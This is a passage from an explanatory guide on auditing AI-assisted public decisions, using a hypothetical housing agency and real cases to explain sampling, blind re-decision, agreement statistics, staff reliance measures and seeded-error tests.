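Yorke's experiment illustrates two of these rows. Yorke lost the raw outputs of a larger test with 17 configurations when the cloud environment that stored them disappeared, and could analyse only the eight for which labels and scores survived. Yorke also called the model by a name that the provider could point to a new version at any time. After rerunning the default configuration five months later, Yorke could not separate the effects of configuration from changes over time. A housing agency that records only "the model", and not its version, will have the same problem when a tenant appeals.

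Cobbe and colleagues don't recommend recording everything. A huge archive of personal data is a privacy risk, and reviewers can't find what they need in it. For instance, the agency doesn't have to film its officers' screens if it keeps the screen layout and the data displayed.

If a field is missing, the agency can't show that the step took place, although the decision may still have been correct. A refusal with no trace of a human review therefore fails a criterion that requires a recorded one. If the field is empty in every file, the system probably never recorded that information, and the agency can only fix this for future cases.

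The auditor should ask again for missing records, but shouldn't replace an incomplete file with a complete one from another case. Officers in a hurry may well both keep poor records and make more mistakes, in which case replacing their files would make the agency look better than it is. It's better to report the error rate as a range. If 10 of 100 files are too incomplete to decide again and 8 of the other 90 contain wrong decisions, the error rate among the 100 is between 8% and 18%. Exclusions can change results a lot. In Yorke's data, keeping only the questions on which all eight configurations agreed raised the default configuration's measured accuracy from 69.6% to 79.0%, although none of its answers changed.

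Records with every field filled in can still be useless. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, examined 25 statements in which online platforms gave their reasons for restricting content or accounts. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. One platform had put "VIDE", French for "empty", in the compulsory field for the facts. Another admitted that it had copied a date from elsewhere so that the statement could be uploaded. The sample is small, and a language model did the coding, which Brandes then checked. Still, "VIDE" would pass any software check for blank fields, so somebody has to read the reasons. Reading many together helps, because a stock phrase that looks plausible in one file stands out when it appears in three hundred.

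Brandes also constructed a false record that passed every automated check and read convincingly. An auditor can catch such a record only by comparing it with one that the decision-maker doesn't control, such as the system's own log. In a survey Brandes cites, one practitioner described colleagues changing records in bulk before an audit and changing them back afterwards. A sensible auditor therefore copies the logs before telling anyone which cases are in the sample.

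### Choosing the cases

In a simple random sample, every decision has the same chance of selection, so the sample's error rate is a fair estimate of the overall rate. In a stratified sample, the auditor divides the decisions into groups and draws at random from each. This guarantees enough cases from small groups, but the auditor must weight each group's results by the group's size before combining them.

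A risk-based sample consists of the cases most likely to be wrong, such as refusals that an officer approved in ten seconds, and it finds more errors per hour of work. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, ranks decisions by how much the score changes when the auditor resets inputs that reflect characteristics such as sex, race and age. In a test on public data, reviewing the top 5% of decisions found 55% of the people who had missed a favourable result because of those inputs, compared with 6% when selecting people by group. But the method only detects the influence of inputs that the auditor has marked as suspect, so it would miss the tenant whose file contained an old job.

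Risk-based samples also can't give an overall error rate. If half of the ten-second refusals are wrong, the agency's auditor still knows little about the other decisions. The auditor would do best to draw a random sample to estimate the overall rate and a separate risk-based sample to look for faults.

The refusals that nobody appealed need a random sample of their own. A sample of 400 from all 40,000 applications would contain about 300 approvals and only 93 unappealed refusals. If 9 of the 93 were wrong, the number of wrong refusals among all unappealed refusals could plausibly be anywhere from about 480 to 1,620. Auditors can't reliably estimate that number from the appeal files, since people who appeal may have stronger cases or better help than those who don't.

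The American food benefit programme, SNAP, has a separate "negative sample" of cases in which an applicant was unsuccessful or a household lost its benefits. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service reports a national error rate of 44.5% for the 2023 fiscal year. NCDHHS's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program*, a table of state results for 2024, gives a national rate of 43.81% and a rate of 82.30% for Georgia. The New Mexico Health Care Authority's *SNAP Performance Report* explains that an unclear letter counts as an error even if the refusal was correct, so these figures don't mean that nearly half the refusals were wrong. Anyone copying the method should report wrong decisions and unclear letters separately.

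### How many clean cases are enough

Sometimes the auditor expects to find no failures and wants to know how many clean cases would be convincing. Suppose that 5% of the agency's refusals lack a recorded human review. A refusal drawn at random then has a 0.95 chance of having one, and the chance that n refusals all have one is 0.95ⁿ. This is 0.051 for 58 refusals and 0.0485 for 59.

If 5% or more of the refusals lacked a review, a run of 59 clean cases would occur less than one time in twenty. Auditors describe this as 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. For another limit p, the required number of clean cases is ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p), rounded up. That gives 29 cases for a limit of 10% and 299 for a limit of 1%.

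The rule is easy to misuse:

- A rate just below 5% would still leave almost 490 of the agency's 9,800 refusals without a recorded review.
- A single failure breaks the rule, and drawing a few more cases doesn't repair it. An auditor who wants to allow for one failure has to plan for 93 cases from the start.
- The draw must be random. Fifty-nine clean files chosen by a team leader mostly show that the team leader can recognise a clean file.
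- The auditor has to notice every failure. With a test that detects only half of them, 59 clean cases support a failure rate below 10%, not 5%.

### Deciding the cases again

Wrong refusals are harder to count than missing reviews because someone has to establish what the right answer was. In a blind re-decision, qualified people decide a case again without seeing the AI's output or the original result. The agency could do this as follows.

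1. **Choose the panel.** Two assessors decide each case independently, and a third is available for disputes. None of them worked on the original cases. At least one should come from outside the agency, perhaps a welfare lawyer, since colleagues may share the same bad habits.
2. **Agree on the standard.** Before they start, the assessors write down which rules apply and what counts as wrong, and practise on cases outside the sample.
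3. **Hide the answers.** The auditor removes the recommendation, the score, the officer's notes, the letter, and any sign of an appeal. If every file is a refusal, the assessors will soon realise it, so the auditor mixes in some approvals.
4. **Restore the file to the date of the decision.** The assessors see what the officer could have seen. If the tenant lost a second job after the refusal, that doesn't make the refusal wrong.
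5. **Check the facts.** The auditor then adds verified facts about the applicant's situation on that date, and the assessors decide again.
6. **Compare.** Only after both assessors have recorded their decisions and reasons does the auditor reveal the original result.

The fifth step takes the most work, but without it the audit can count a wrong decision as right. If the tenant's file shows wages and no end date, careful assessors who see only that file will refuse her just as the officer did. Their decision on the original file is still worth keeping because it shows whether a careful officer could have avoided the mistake. The second decision, made on the verified facts, determines the error rate.

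Assessors will disagree about some cases, and the raw percentage of agreement can be misleading. Suppose a careful assessor finds that about 10% of the refusals were wrong. A lazy colleague who refused everyone without opening a file would agree with her about 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by taking out the agreement that two people would reach by chance, given how often each of them approves:

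kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose the agency's two assessors decide 400 refusals again. They both approve 30, both refuse 346, and disagree about 24, with each approving 12 that the other refuses. They agree on 376 cases, or 94%. Each approves 10.5% of the cases, so by chance they would both approve about 1.1% and both refuse about 80.1%, or 81.2% in total. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the lazy colleague. For these assessors it is (0.94 − 0.812) ÷ (1 − 0.812), or about 0.68.

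Under a common rule of thumb, a score of about 0.6 to 0.8 counts as substantial agreement. The 24 disputed files are more informative than the score. If most of the disputes are about how to count irregular overtime, the rule is probably unclear and the agency's officers are probably applying it inconsistently too.

The third assessor decides the disputed cases without knowing who gave which answer. In some of them, the rules may allow either result. The auditor shouldn't count those as wrong, but should report how many there were. Suppose the third assessor finds that 10 of the 24 disputed refusals were wrong. Together with the 30 that both assessors would have approved, that makes 40 wrong refusals.

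High agreement doesn't guarantee correct answers. All eight of Yorke's configurations gave the same topic for 191 questions on which the human coders had chosen a different one. Mistakes by assessors matter more when wrong decisions are rare. If 5% of refusals were wrong and the assessors mistakenly judged 5% of the correct ones to be wrong, they would report an error rate of almost 10%. Rechecking every apparent error helps, but some of the refusals that seemed correct also need rechecking, or the estimate will be too low.

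### The Inspector General's review of denied care

In a 2022 report, the Inspector General used a similar method on a large scale to review Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide publicly funded health cover for a fixed payment per patient and so may gain from refusing care. The review was not about AI, but the method doesn't depend on who or what made the first decision.

Fifteen of the largest insurers listed all 282,830 denials they issued from 1 to 7 June 2019. The Inspector General's staff divided these into seven groups by type of request and by how many denials the insurer had issued, then drew a random sample from each, 500 denials in all. They excluded 70 that didn't qualify, such as duplicate claims and requests for gym memberships. The remaining 430 consisted of 247 refusals to authorise care in advance and 183 refusals to pay for care that patients had already received.

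Specialists in Medicare's rules examined every case, and a physician examined those that depended on medical need. The denial normally stood if the physician thought the care was unnecessary. If the physician thought it was necessary, a panel of three physicians had to agree before the case could count against the insurer.

The HHS Office of Inspector General estimated that 13.3% of the requests to authorise care that the insurers refused in a single week met Medicare's coverage rules (95% confidence interval 8.9% to 19.3%). That is about 1,631 of 12,273 refusals. Within three months, the insurers had reversed only about a fifth of those 1,631.

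The review was only partly blind, because the reviewers knew that every case was a denial and could see the insurer's reasons. That could have made them either more deferential or more suspicious. The panel probably lowered the estimate, since it mainly rechecked findings that went against the insurers.

There was also disagreement about which standard applied. Some insurers had used clinical criteria that Medicare's rules don't contain, such as requiring an X-ray before a CT scan. The Inspector General couldn't tell from the regulator's guidance whether this was allowed, so insurers may be able to defend some of the denials in the 13.3%.

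Pandya reports that the insurers' trade association instead called the sample "extraordinarily small", with 247 requests from one week and concerns about only 33 of them. This is a weak objection to the estimate for that week. The precision of a random sample depends mostly on how many cases it contains and hardly at all on their share of the total, and the confidence interval already reflects the sample's size. Even the lower end of that interval would mean about 1,090 wrongly refused requests in a week. The objection is stronger against extending the result to the whole year, because one week in June may not be typical.

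The same office had reported in 2018 that insurers overturned about 75% of the denials that people appealed between 2014 and 2016. The comparison with 13.3% is loose because the years differ and the 75% figure includes refusals to pay. But anyone who had used the appeals to estimate how many denials were wrong would probably have guessed several times too many.

### An estimate for the agency

The auditor of the housing agency draws 400 of the 9,310 unappealed refusals at random, and the panel finds that 40 of them (10%) were wrong. At that rate, about 931 people were wrongly refused and did not appeal.

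Another sample of 400 would have given a somewhat different number. The Wilson interval shows how far off the estimate could plausibly be. Here p is the error rate in the sample, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.10 and n = 400, the interval runs from 7.4% to 13.3%, or from roughly 690 to 1,240 people. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives a similar answer here but is unreliable when errors are rare. With no errors in 59 cases, for example, its interval would run from zero to zero.

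The Wilson interval covers only sampling error and assumes that the panel was always right. If the third assessor had upheld all 24 disputed refusals, the estimate would have been about 700 people, and if they had rejected them all, about 1,260. The auditor should give this range next to the interval to show that a bigger sample wouldn't remove all of the doubt. A bigger sample would also take much longer to assess. At half an hour per case, two assessors already need 400 hours, and halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many cases.

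The result settles the argument between the agency's director and the tenants' lawyer about what the 60% success rate on appeal means. If the unappealed cases had been as strong as the appealed ones, about 5,590 of them would have been wrongly decided, which is far outside the interval. But the estimate of 931 is well above the 294 people who appealed and won, so most people with a good case never appealed. In each of those cases, an officer had let the AI's mistake through.

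The auditor should give the agency the 40 files straight away, since each concerns someone who should have had help with the rent. The files of the other 890 or so people are among the 8,910 that nobody has reopened.

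## Judging whether staff rely on the AI as much as they should

The housing agency's officers overrode 200 of the 10,000 refusals that its AI recommended. An auditor can't judge from that rate whether the officers relied on the AI as much as they should without also estimating how often the AI was wrong. The officers would have been right in every case if those 200 refusals were the AI's only mistakes, but all 200 overrides would have been errors if it had made none.

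### How many wrong recommendations officers caught

The panel that re-decided a sample of unappealed refusals has already produced most of that estimate, but it still has to review the overrides. There are only 200, so the auditor can give the panel all of them, mixed in with other files. Suppose the panel sides with the officer in 150 cases and with the AI in the other 50, where the officer approved support for someone who didn't qualify.

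The AI's wrong refusals then total about 1,375, counting the 150 that officers caught, the 294 that the agency reversed on appeal, and the roughly 931 that nobody appealed.

| | AI wrong to recommend refusal | AI right to recommend refusal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer overrode the AI | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Officer followed the AI | 1,225 | 8,575 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,375 | 8,625 | 10,000 |

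Officers caught about 11% of the wrong recommendations (150 ÷ 1,375). Of those 1,375, 931 are an estimate from a sample. That estimate could plausibly be from 690 to 1,240, which would put the catch rate between about 9% and 13%. The auditor's pass mark was 80%, or 1,100 correct reversals, so the agency fails by a wide margin even at 13%.

This calculation assumes that every appeal reached the right result. If some of the 196 people who lost their appeals should have won, officers missed more errors than the table shows. Even if all 196 should have won, the catch rate would fall only to about 9.5%.

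The officers' judgement is better than the 11% suggests. Three-quarters of their overrides were right, although only about 14% of the recommended refusals were wrong. Had they picked 200 refusals out of a hat, they would have caught 27 or 28 wrong ones instead of 150. So when officers disagree with the AI, they usually have a good reason, but they rarely disagree. (They may also be catching only the glaring mistakes, in which case more disagreement would not be as accurate.)

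Setting a target for overrides, perhaps 14% to match the AI's error rate, would be a bad way for a manager to respond. Officers could meet it by reversing 1,400 refusals at random, and about 1,200 of those refusals would have been correct.

Some mistakes also can't be caught from the file. The auditor should therefore report a second catch rate that covers only the errors a careful reader could have spotted, using the panel's decisions on the original files to identify them. If that rate is much higher than 11%, the agency mostly has a data problem. If it is about the same, the problem is in how officers review the files.

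The table also leaves out the 30,000 approvals. Officers accepted all of them, so they caught none of the AI's errors there. Estimating how many errors there were would require a separate sample.

### Low override rates in Polish job centres

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. The system used a points formula rather than machine learning, but as at the agency, a computer made a recommendation and a clerk made the final choice. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, early statistics indicated that clerks overrode the result in just under 1 in 100 cases. In a later count, corrections were below 4%.

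About 30% of people ended up in the third profile, for whom job centres had little to offer in practice, so a wrong profile could deprive someone of most of the available help. But neither figure comes with an error rate, and the law defined the profiles so loosely that two careful clerks could have disagreed about the right one. The clerks' reasons for not overriding are stronger evidence of over-reliance. Most lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and they feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned the decision.

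Some Polish caseworkers also got around the formula by changing the answers they entered. The computer then recommended the profile they wanted, and the record showed that they had accepted its advice. A housing officer could likewise delete the tenant's old job from her file and rerun the model. The model would then recommend approval, the officer would accept, and the error the officer had caught would not count as an override. Before relying on any override rate, an auditor should search the logs for inputs edited shortly before a second run.

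### Review times

Re-deciding cases is slow, so it helps to know where to look first. Time per case is the easiest indicator to find in live records, and it is sometimes strong evidence that staff are not relying on the AI as they should.

The best-known example is from the American health insurer Cigna, whose system allowed doctors to reject a claim without opening the patient's file. Its doctors denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal documents that ProPublica examined with The Capitol Forum. One doctor denied roughly 60,000 claims in a single month, which would allow less than ten seconds for each even if the doctor spent 160 hours that month on nothing else.

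Cigna (2023) replied that the process, known as PxDx, uses simple software rather than AI to match the codes a doctor submits against those accepted under its coverage policies. It added that the check happens after treatment, so nobody is denied care, and that most people face no additional costs. These points are relevant to how much harm the denials did and whether they were AI-assisted decisions, but they don't explain how a doctor can review a claim in 1.2 seconds.

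The review time doesn't show that the denials were wrong, however. If two codes plainly don't match, a correct denial may take no longer than an incorrect one. An auditor could conclude from the logs that the doctors' review added almost nothing, but would have to re-decide a sample of the claims to find out how many patients or doctors the insurer should have paid.

At the housing agency, the auditor could ask an experienced officer to read a few files as fast as possible while still understanding them. If the quickest takes three minutes, an officer who refused someone after forty seconds didn't read the file. Spending half an hour doesn't show that an officer did read it, because they may have left it open during lunch. The auditor should therefore look at the share of decisions made in under three minutes rather than the average time, which a few files left open can raise enough to hide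 many rushed decisions. Logs of which documents the officer opened are better evidence than timings.

### Identical reasons and differences between officers

An auditor can also compare each officer's written reasons with the explanation that the AI displayed. If the officer's text merely repeats the explanation, it is no evidence that the officer checked anything. A reason that mentions a fact from the file that the AI's explanation left out is much better evidence. Some repetition is innocent, because people refused for having incomes above the limit will all get similar reasons. The auditor should therefore concentrate on files that differ from each other but have the same reason.

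*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) recommends a justification field that staff complete in their own words. This would help, but an officer in a hurry can have a chatbot write the justification.

Differences between officers' override rates are informative if the agency allocates cases at random. Suppose 20 officers each receive 500 recommended refusals a year. If each officer had the same 2% chance of overriding a refusal, they would average 10 overrides each, and nearly all of them would make between 4 and 16. An officer with no overrides, or with 60, is treating the recommendations differently from the rest.

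The auditor can't tell from the numbers which officer is doing the better job. The officer with 60 may be the only one who checks when a job ended, or may approve anyone who sounds desperate. The auditor therefore has to send some of both officers' cases to the panel. If the agency gives its most difficult files to senior staff, the numbers aren't comparable, because those officers should override more often.

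In Poland, the use of the computer's result varied between job centres, so an applicant's chance of a real review depended on where they lived. AlgorithmWatch reports that the result was final in some centres and one part of a broader assessment in others, and that in some cases staff adjusted it to suit the unemployed person. A national override rate averages over these differences.

### When disagreeing takes more work than agreeing

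The design of the screen can make it easier to accept a recommendation than to reject it. The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which recommends migrants for particular immigration decisions or enforcement action. Documents that a campaign group obtained after a year of information requests show that officials must explain in writing why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* asks what is to stop officials with heavy backlogs from rubber-stamping the recommendations when accepting them is so much less work.

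In an account quoted by the ICO, the Home Office says that IPIC "provides recommendations only", that a member of staff considers each one, and that there are no targets for how many they accept or reject. Even if all of that is true, the objection still stands, because staff may well have targets for how many cases they complete, and accepting a recommendation completes a case faster.

In August 2025, Privacy International filed a 94-page complaint with the regulator about IPIC and a second tool, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool. According to Computer Weekly, the complaint alleges that "design nudges" encourage caseworkers to accept the tools' recommendations with little scrutiny. The public record doesn't show what share of recommendations were wrong, or what share of the wrong ones officials rejected. Without these figures, the alleged nudges are a plausible cause of over-reliance,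 but we can't tell how much over-reliance there is.

People sometimes override an AI even when that takes more effort than accepting its recommendation. Staff who screened reports in a child-welfare system followed a risk tool less often when it displayed an incorrect score, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. An auditor should measure how much the extra effort affects decisions instead of assuming that it does. At the housing agency, the auditor could time both routes through the software. If accepting takes one click and overriding takes ten minutes, the agency could require a one-line reason for both for a few months and see whether officers catch more wrong refusals. Counting overrides wouldn't be enough, since an easier route might only produce more bad ones.

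### Why surveys of trust aren't enough

It would be much cheaper to ask officers about their trust in the AI. Researchers use the term trust calibration for the match between how much people trust a system and how well it performs. An officer with well-calibrated trust would know that the agency's AI is right about 86% of the time when it recommends a refusal. It's better to ask officers how many of 100 recommended refusals they think are right than to have them rate "I trust the system" from one to five, because nobody knows which rating corresponds to 86%.

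Even then, people's answers are only loosely related to what they do. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who said they relied more on an AI system also tended to follow its advice more often. The correlation was 0.425, so stated reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice. Participants who used the underlying evidence more tended to report relying on the AI less. At the agency, the officers who admit to doubts about the AI might be the ones who open the wage records, but the auditor would need the logs to confirm it.

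The Polish figures support the same conclusion. In the government's evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed, yet clerks almost never overrode it. The comparison is rough because the opinions came from job centres and the overrides from individual clerks. Still, a survey showing low trust would have been poor evidence that clerks were checking the results.

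Reliance can also grow without anyone noticing. Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much they should. They argue that repeated satisfactory use increases reliance, and that serious failures may be too rare to reduce it again. They offer this as a perspective and have no new data, but it could plausibly happen at the agency. If an officer receives 500 recommended refusals a year, about 69 are wrong. The officer catches seven or eight of these. Appeals overturn about 15 more, which the officer may or may not hear about. To the officer, the other 46 or 47 look the same as correct refusals.

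### Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's

The catch rate has a weakness of its own. When an officer accepts a wrong refusal, ordinary records don't show whether the AI talked the officer out of the right answer or whether the officer would have made the same mistake alone. To separate the two, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, have people decide first, then show them the AI's advice, then let them decide again. They set aside the cases in which the first judgement already matches the advice, because nobody can observe reliance there. For the rest, they use two measures:

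- **Relative AI reliance** covers the cases in which the AI is right and the person was at first wrong. It is the share in which the person switches to the AI's answer.
- **Relative self-reliance** covers the cases in which the AI is wrong and the person was at first right. It is the share in which the person sticks to their own answer.

Suppose the agency does this for 500 randomly chosen applications, hiding the AI's recommendation until the officer has entered a provisional decision. The officer and the AI agree on 400. The panel then establishes whether the officer or the AI was right on each of the other 100.

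| First judgements that differed from the AI's | Officer switches | Officer holds firm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, officer first wrong | 42 | 18 | 60 |
| AI wrong, officer first right | 26 | 14 | 40 |

Relative AI reliance is 42 ÷ 60, or 0.70. Relative self-reliance is 14 ÷ 40, or 0.35. Officers accept most of the AI's good corrections, but they abandon a correct judgement in almost two-thirds of the cases where the AI contradicts it.

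Simpler measures would not show this. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two of them. The agreement fraction is the share of all final decisions that match the AI's. Here it is 468 out of 500, or about 94%, if officers keep the 400 decisions on which they initially agreed with the AI. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer, which here is 68%. Neither figure would change if the AI had been right every time.

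Combining the two measures into one score isn't much better, although some of the studies cited in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) do so. An officer who always switched to the AI's answer would score 1 on AI reliance and 0 on self-reliance, and one who never switched would score the reverse. Both would average 0.5, but the first would accept every wrong refusal.

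If the decision is an amount of money instead of a yes or no, researchers often use the "weight of advice", which is how far someone moves from their first answer towards the AI's. An officer who first works out £600 a month, sees the AI's £400 and awards £450 has moved three-quarters of the way. As with the switch fraction, the auditor can't say whether the officer should have moved until someone has established the right amount.

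The table also shows that the officers' first judgements were right in 40 of the 100 disputed cases and their final decisions in 56, while the AI was right in 60. The AI's advice improved the officers' decisions, but the agency would have got four more of these cases right by following the AI in every one.

That is a poor argument for removing the officers, because it counts every mistake equally. A tenant who wrongly loses her rent support may lose her home, whereas a wrong approval costs the agency some money. The officers could also do much better. If they had kept their first answer in 30 of the 40 cases where it was right, they would have decided 72 of the disputed cases correctly, well above the AI's total.

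Whether officers can judge when to follow the AI depends on the kind of mistakes it makes. Schemmer and colleagues point out that if its errors were all random and undetectable, people would do best to follow it every time, provided it was more accurate than they are on average. Judging case by case only helps if some errors have a recognisable pattern. Errors caused by late wage data probably have one, so the agency could teach officers to check any job without recent payments.

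### How far to rely on the two measures

The 0.35 is imprecise because the second row has only 40 cases. Its Wilson interval runs from 0.22 to 0.50, and the interval for the 0.70 runs from 0.57 to 0.80. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger because decisions by the same officer tend to resemble each other.

The exercise probably also makes the agency look better than it is. Officers who have to commit to an answer first will read the file, whereas in ordinary work they can see the AI's recommendation from the start. The 0.35 is also not comparable with the 11% catch rate, because the catch rate includes cases that the officer would have got wrong without the AI, and the two measures leave those cases out. The people whom both the officer and the AI misjudge need protection most, because nobody inside the agency has noticed that anything is wrong, so an auditor should report the catch rate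 alongside the two measures.

There is no established pass mark for appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies and found three competing views of what appropriate reliance is. Twenty of the studies used novices, who may behave quite differently from officers with years of casework behind them. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations improved appropriate reliance by a few percentage points overall, but not because people caught more wrong advice. An agency that responds to a low score by adding an explanation to the screen should therefore test whether it has worked.

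### What interviews add

Records can show that officers let wrong refusals through, but they are poor evidence of why, which the agency needs to know before it can fix anything. Research on over-reliance has mostly looked for the cause in how people think. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) adds the setting in which they work. The study used several methods to examine the Polish system. It found that factors relating to policy, organisation, professionalism and technology shaped whether frontline staff could oversee the system, and none of these would be obvious from a log of clicks.

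An auditor could start by checking whether officers can override the AI in practice. The agency's written policy may allow any officer to do so, but if officers say they always ask a supervisor first, the supervisor's willingness to be interrupted matters more than the policy. The auditor could then look at workload. An officer expected to complete 40 cases in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has about eleven minutes for each, including any enquiries about a job that may have ended. Officers can explain what they skip when they fall behind.

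General questions tend to get reassuring answers. Almost every officer will say yes to "Do you check the wage data?" The auditor should instead bring two of the officer's own files, a refusal that the panel found to be wrong and a good override, and ask the officer to go through both. Managers should not be present, and the interviews should include a few people who have left. The obvious officers to begin with are those with very high or very low override rates.

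Former staff may speak more freely, but they may also have a grievance. Debbie Day, a former medical director at Cigna, alleged that the company used a dashboard to track how long doctors took to review claims, and that speed influenced raises and bonuses. Managed Healthcare Executive reports that Cigna said it did not use the scores to track individual doctors. An auditor with access to the company could check the dashboard, appraisal forms and bonus criteria to see whether slower doctors earned less.

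People also aren't always aware of how they use a system. Transcripts of discussions between child-welfare caseworkers show that they paid attention to very high and very low risk scores and disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said the tool put too much weight on the past. Caseworkers might not have mentioned in an interview that they disregarded middling scores, so an auditor should also observe some ordinary work and compare override rates for high, middling and low scores.

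Penalties for disagreeing are the hardest subject to raise, because few organisations admit to having any. Polish clerks feared what their supervisors would do if someone questioned an override, understandably, because clerks can blame the computer for a mistake if they followed it but not if they overrode it. At the housing agency, the auditor can compare what happened to officers after the 50 wrong overrides with what happened after the 294 refusals that were overturned on appeal. If supervisors spoke to officers about the wrong overrides but never about the overturned refusals, officers have had a good reason to agree with the AI.

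## Testing staff with deliberately wrong recommendations

The housing agency's officers have a catch rate of about 11% in its live records, but roughly two-thirds of the wrong refusals used to calculate that figure were estimated from a sample. An auditor can get a second measurement by deliberately placing wrong recommendations, called seeded errors, in the officers' queues and counting how many they override. The auditor knows the right answer before the officer opens the file.

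Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, discuss tests of this kind as an alternative to checklists. They warn that the tests require people who know how to run studies, that results from one workplace may not hold in another, and that it is unclear how often to repeat them, such as after a software update or a change of staff. Despite these difficulties, an agency that refuses 9,800 people a year can probably manage a few hundred test files.

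### Building the test files

The safest test cases are copies of old ones with new names and addresses. If the auditor changed the recommendation on a live application and the officer accepted it, the applicant could lose rent support.

The errors should be ones that this AI makes. The audit has already found 150 that officers caught, 294 that the agency reversed on appeal, and 40 that the panel found among the unappealed refusals. The 150 are probably the easiest to spot, since somebody noticed them, so using too many would make officers look better at catching errors than they are. A test set of 120 errors, in proportion to the year's estimated total, would contain 13 that officers caught, 26 from appeals and 81 that nobody challenged. The panel has only 40 of the last kind, so the auditor creates the other 41 by planting the same faults, such as a job with no end date, in other files.

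A careful reader must be able to spot each error. Two assessors with plenty of time review the files first, and the auditor replaces any error that both miss.

The auditor then adds 480 refusals that the panel has confirmed as correct. Without them, an officer could get a perfect score by overriding everything.

Dividing the 600 files among 20 officers gives each officer 30, six of them with a wrong recommendation. Over three months, that is about one test file every two working days. Each officer also receives about 125 real recommended refusals in that time, about 17 of them wrong. The test therefore raises the share of wrong recommendations each officer sees only from 14% to 15%.

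Giving each officer all 30 files in one morning would be quicker, but people work differently when they have many files to check at once. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), experts had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 exam answers. They often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating.

### Protecting staff and applicants

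Officers should know that test files will appear during the quarter, but not which files or how many. Secret testing would give a more natural result, but only once, because officers who found out would reasonably wonder what else management was hiding. Employers in many countries also have to inform or consult staff before monitoring them. Announcing the test probably makes officers more careful, so a low score is stronger evidence of a problem than a high score is of careful checking. The auditor can roughly estimate this effect by comparing scores from the first and last weeks of the quarter.

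Management should also promise in writing that nobody will face discipline over the results. Individual scores would mean little anyway, because if every officer had the same 15% chance of catching each of six errors, seven or eight of the 20 would, on average, catch none.

No test decision may take effect outside the test. Each test file carries a marker that officers can't see, and the software blocks any letter, payment or database entry for a file that has it. The audit team tries this on a few files before the test, then checks every evening that the number of blocked results matches the number of test decisions. The marker also keeps test files out of the agency's statistics and any data it uses to retrain the AI.

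Some officers will phone the employer or write to the applicant, so the contact details in the test files have to lead to the audit team. An officer who asks when the job ended has caught the error, even if they haven't overridden the recommendation yet. At eleven minutes a file, the test also takes about 110 hours of staff time, and real applicants will wait longer unless the agency provides cover.

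After the last file is submitted, each officer gets a private debriefing on the files they misjudged and the facts they overlooked. They can also be asked whether they noticed the problem and followed the AI anyway. Managers receive only totals. The auditor can't reuse the same errors, because officers will recognise them.

### Why people miss rare errors

Airports have used seeded errors for years. Software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and tells the screener afterwards whether they missed one. Without these pictures, most screeners would hardly ever see a weapon, which would make them worse at finding one.

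In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers do an artificial version of baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Wolfe and colleagues later found the same pattern in newly trained airport screeners.

The best evidence from real work comes from breast cancer screening. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary workload over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half the cases had cancer, and they missed 12%. The images were identical, so the clinic's higher miss rate can't be because its cancers were harder to see.

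This is partly because people who seldom find anything stop searching sooner. They also want stronger evidence before reporting something they rarely see, which is often sensible because most of their suspicions will be false alarms. Gaube and colleagues add that people can't stay vigilant through long periods of passive monitoring.

At the housing agency, 14% of recommended refusals are wrong, so errors there aren't rare in this sense. But if the agency improved its AI until only 1% were wrong, officers would probably catch a smaller share of the remaining errors. A test in which a fifth of the recommendations were wrong would then overstate the catch rate. Placing 120 errors at the realistic rate of 1% would take 12,000 files, so the auditor would have to add the errors to real work slowly, as the hospital researchers did.

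### What 18 catches out of 120 mean

Suppose the agency's officers produce these results.

| | AI's recommendation wrong | AI's recommendation right |
|---|---|---|
| Officer overrode it | 18 | 3 |
| Officer followed it | 102 | 477 |
| Total | 120 | 480 |

In the test, officers caught 15% of the wrong recommendations (Wilson interval about 10% to 22%) and wrongly rejected 0.6% of the right ones. Both figures are close to those from the live records, where officers caught 11% and wrongly rejected 0.6%. The test should give a somewhat higher catch rate, because the auditor left out errors that nobody could have spotted.

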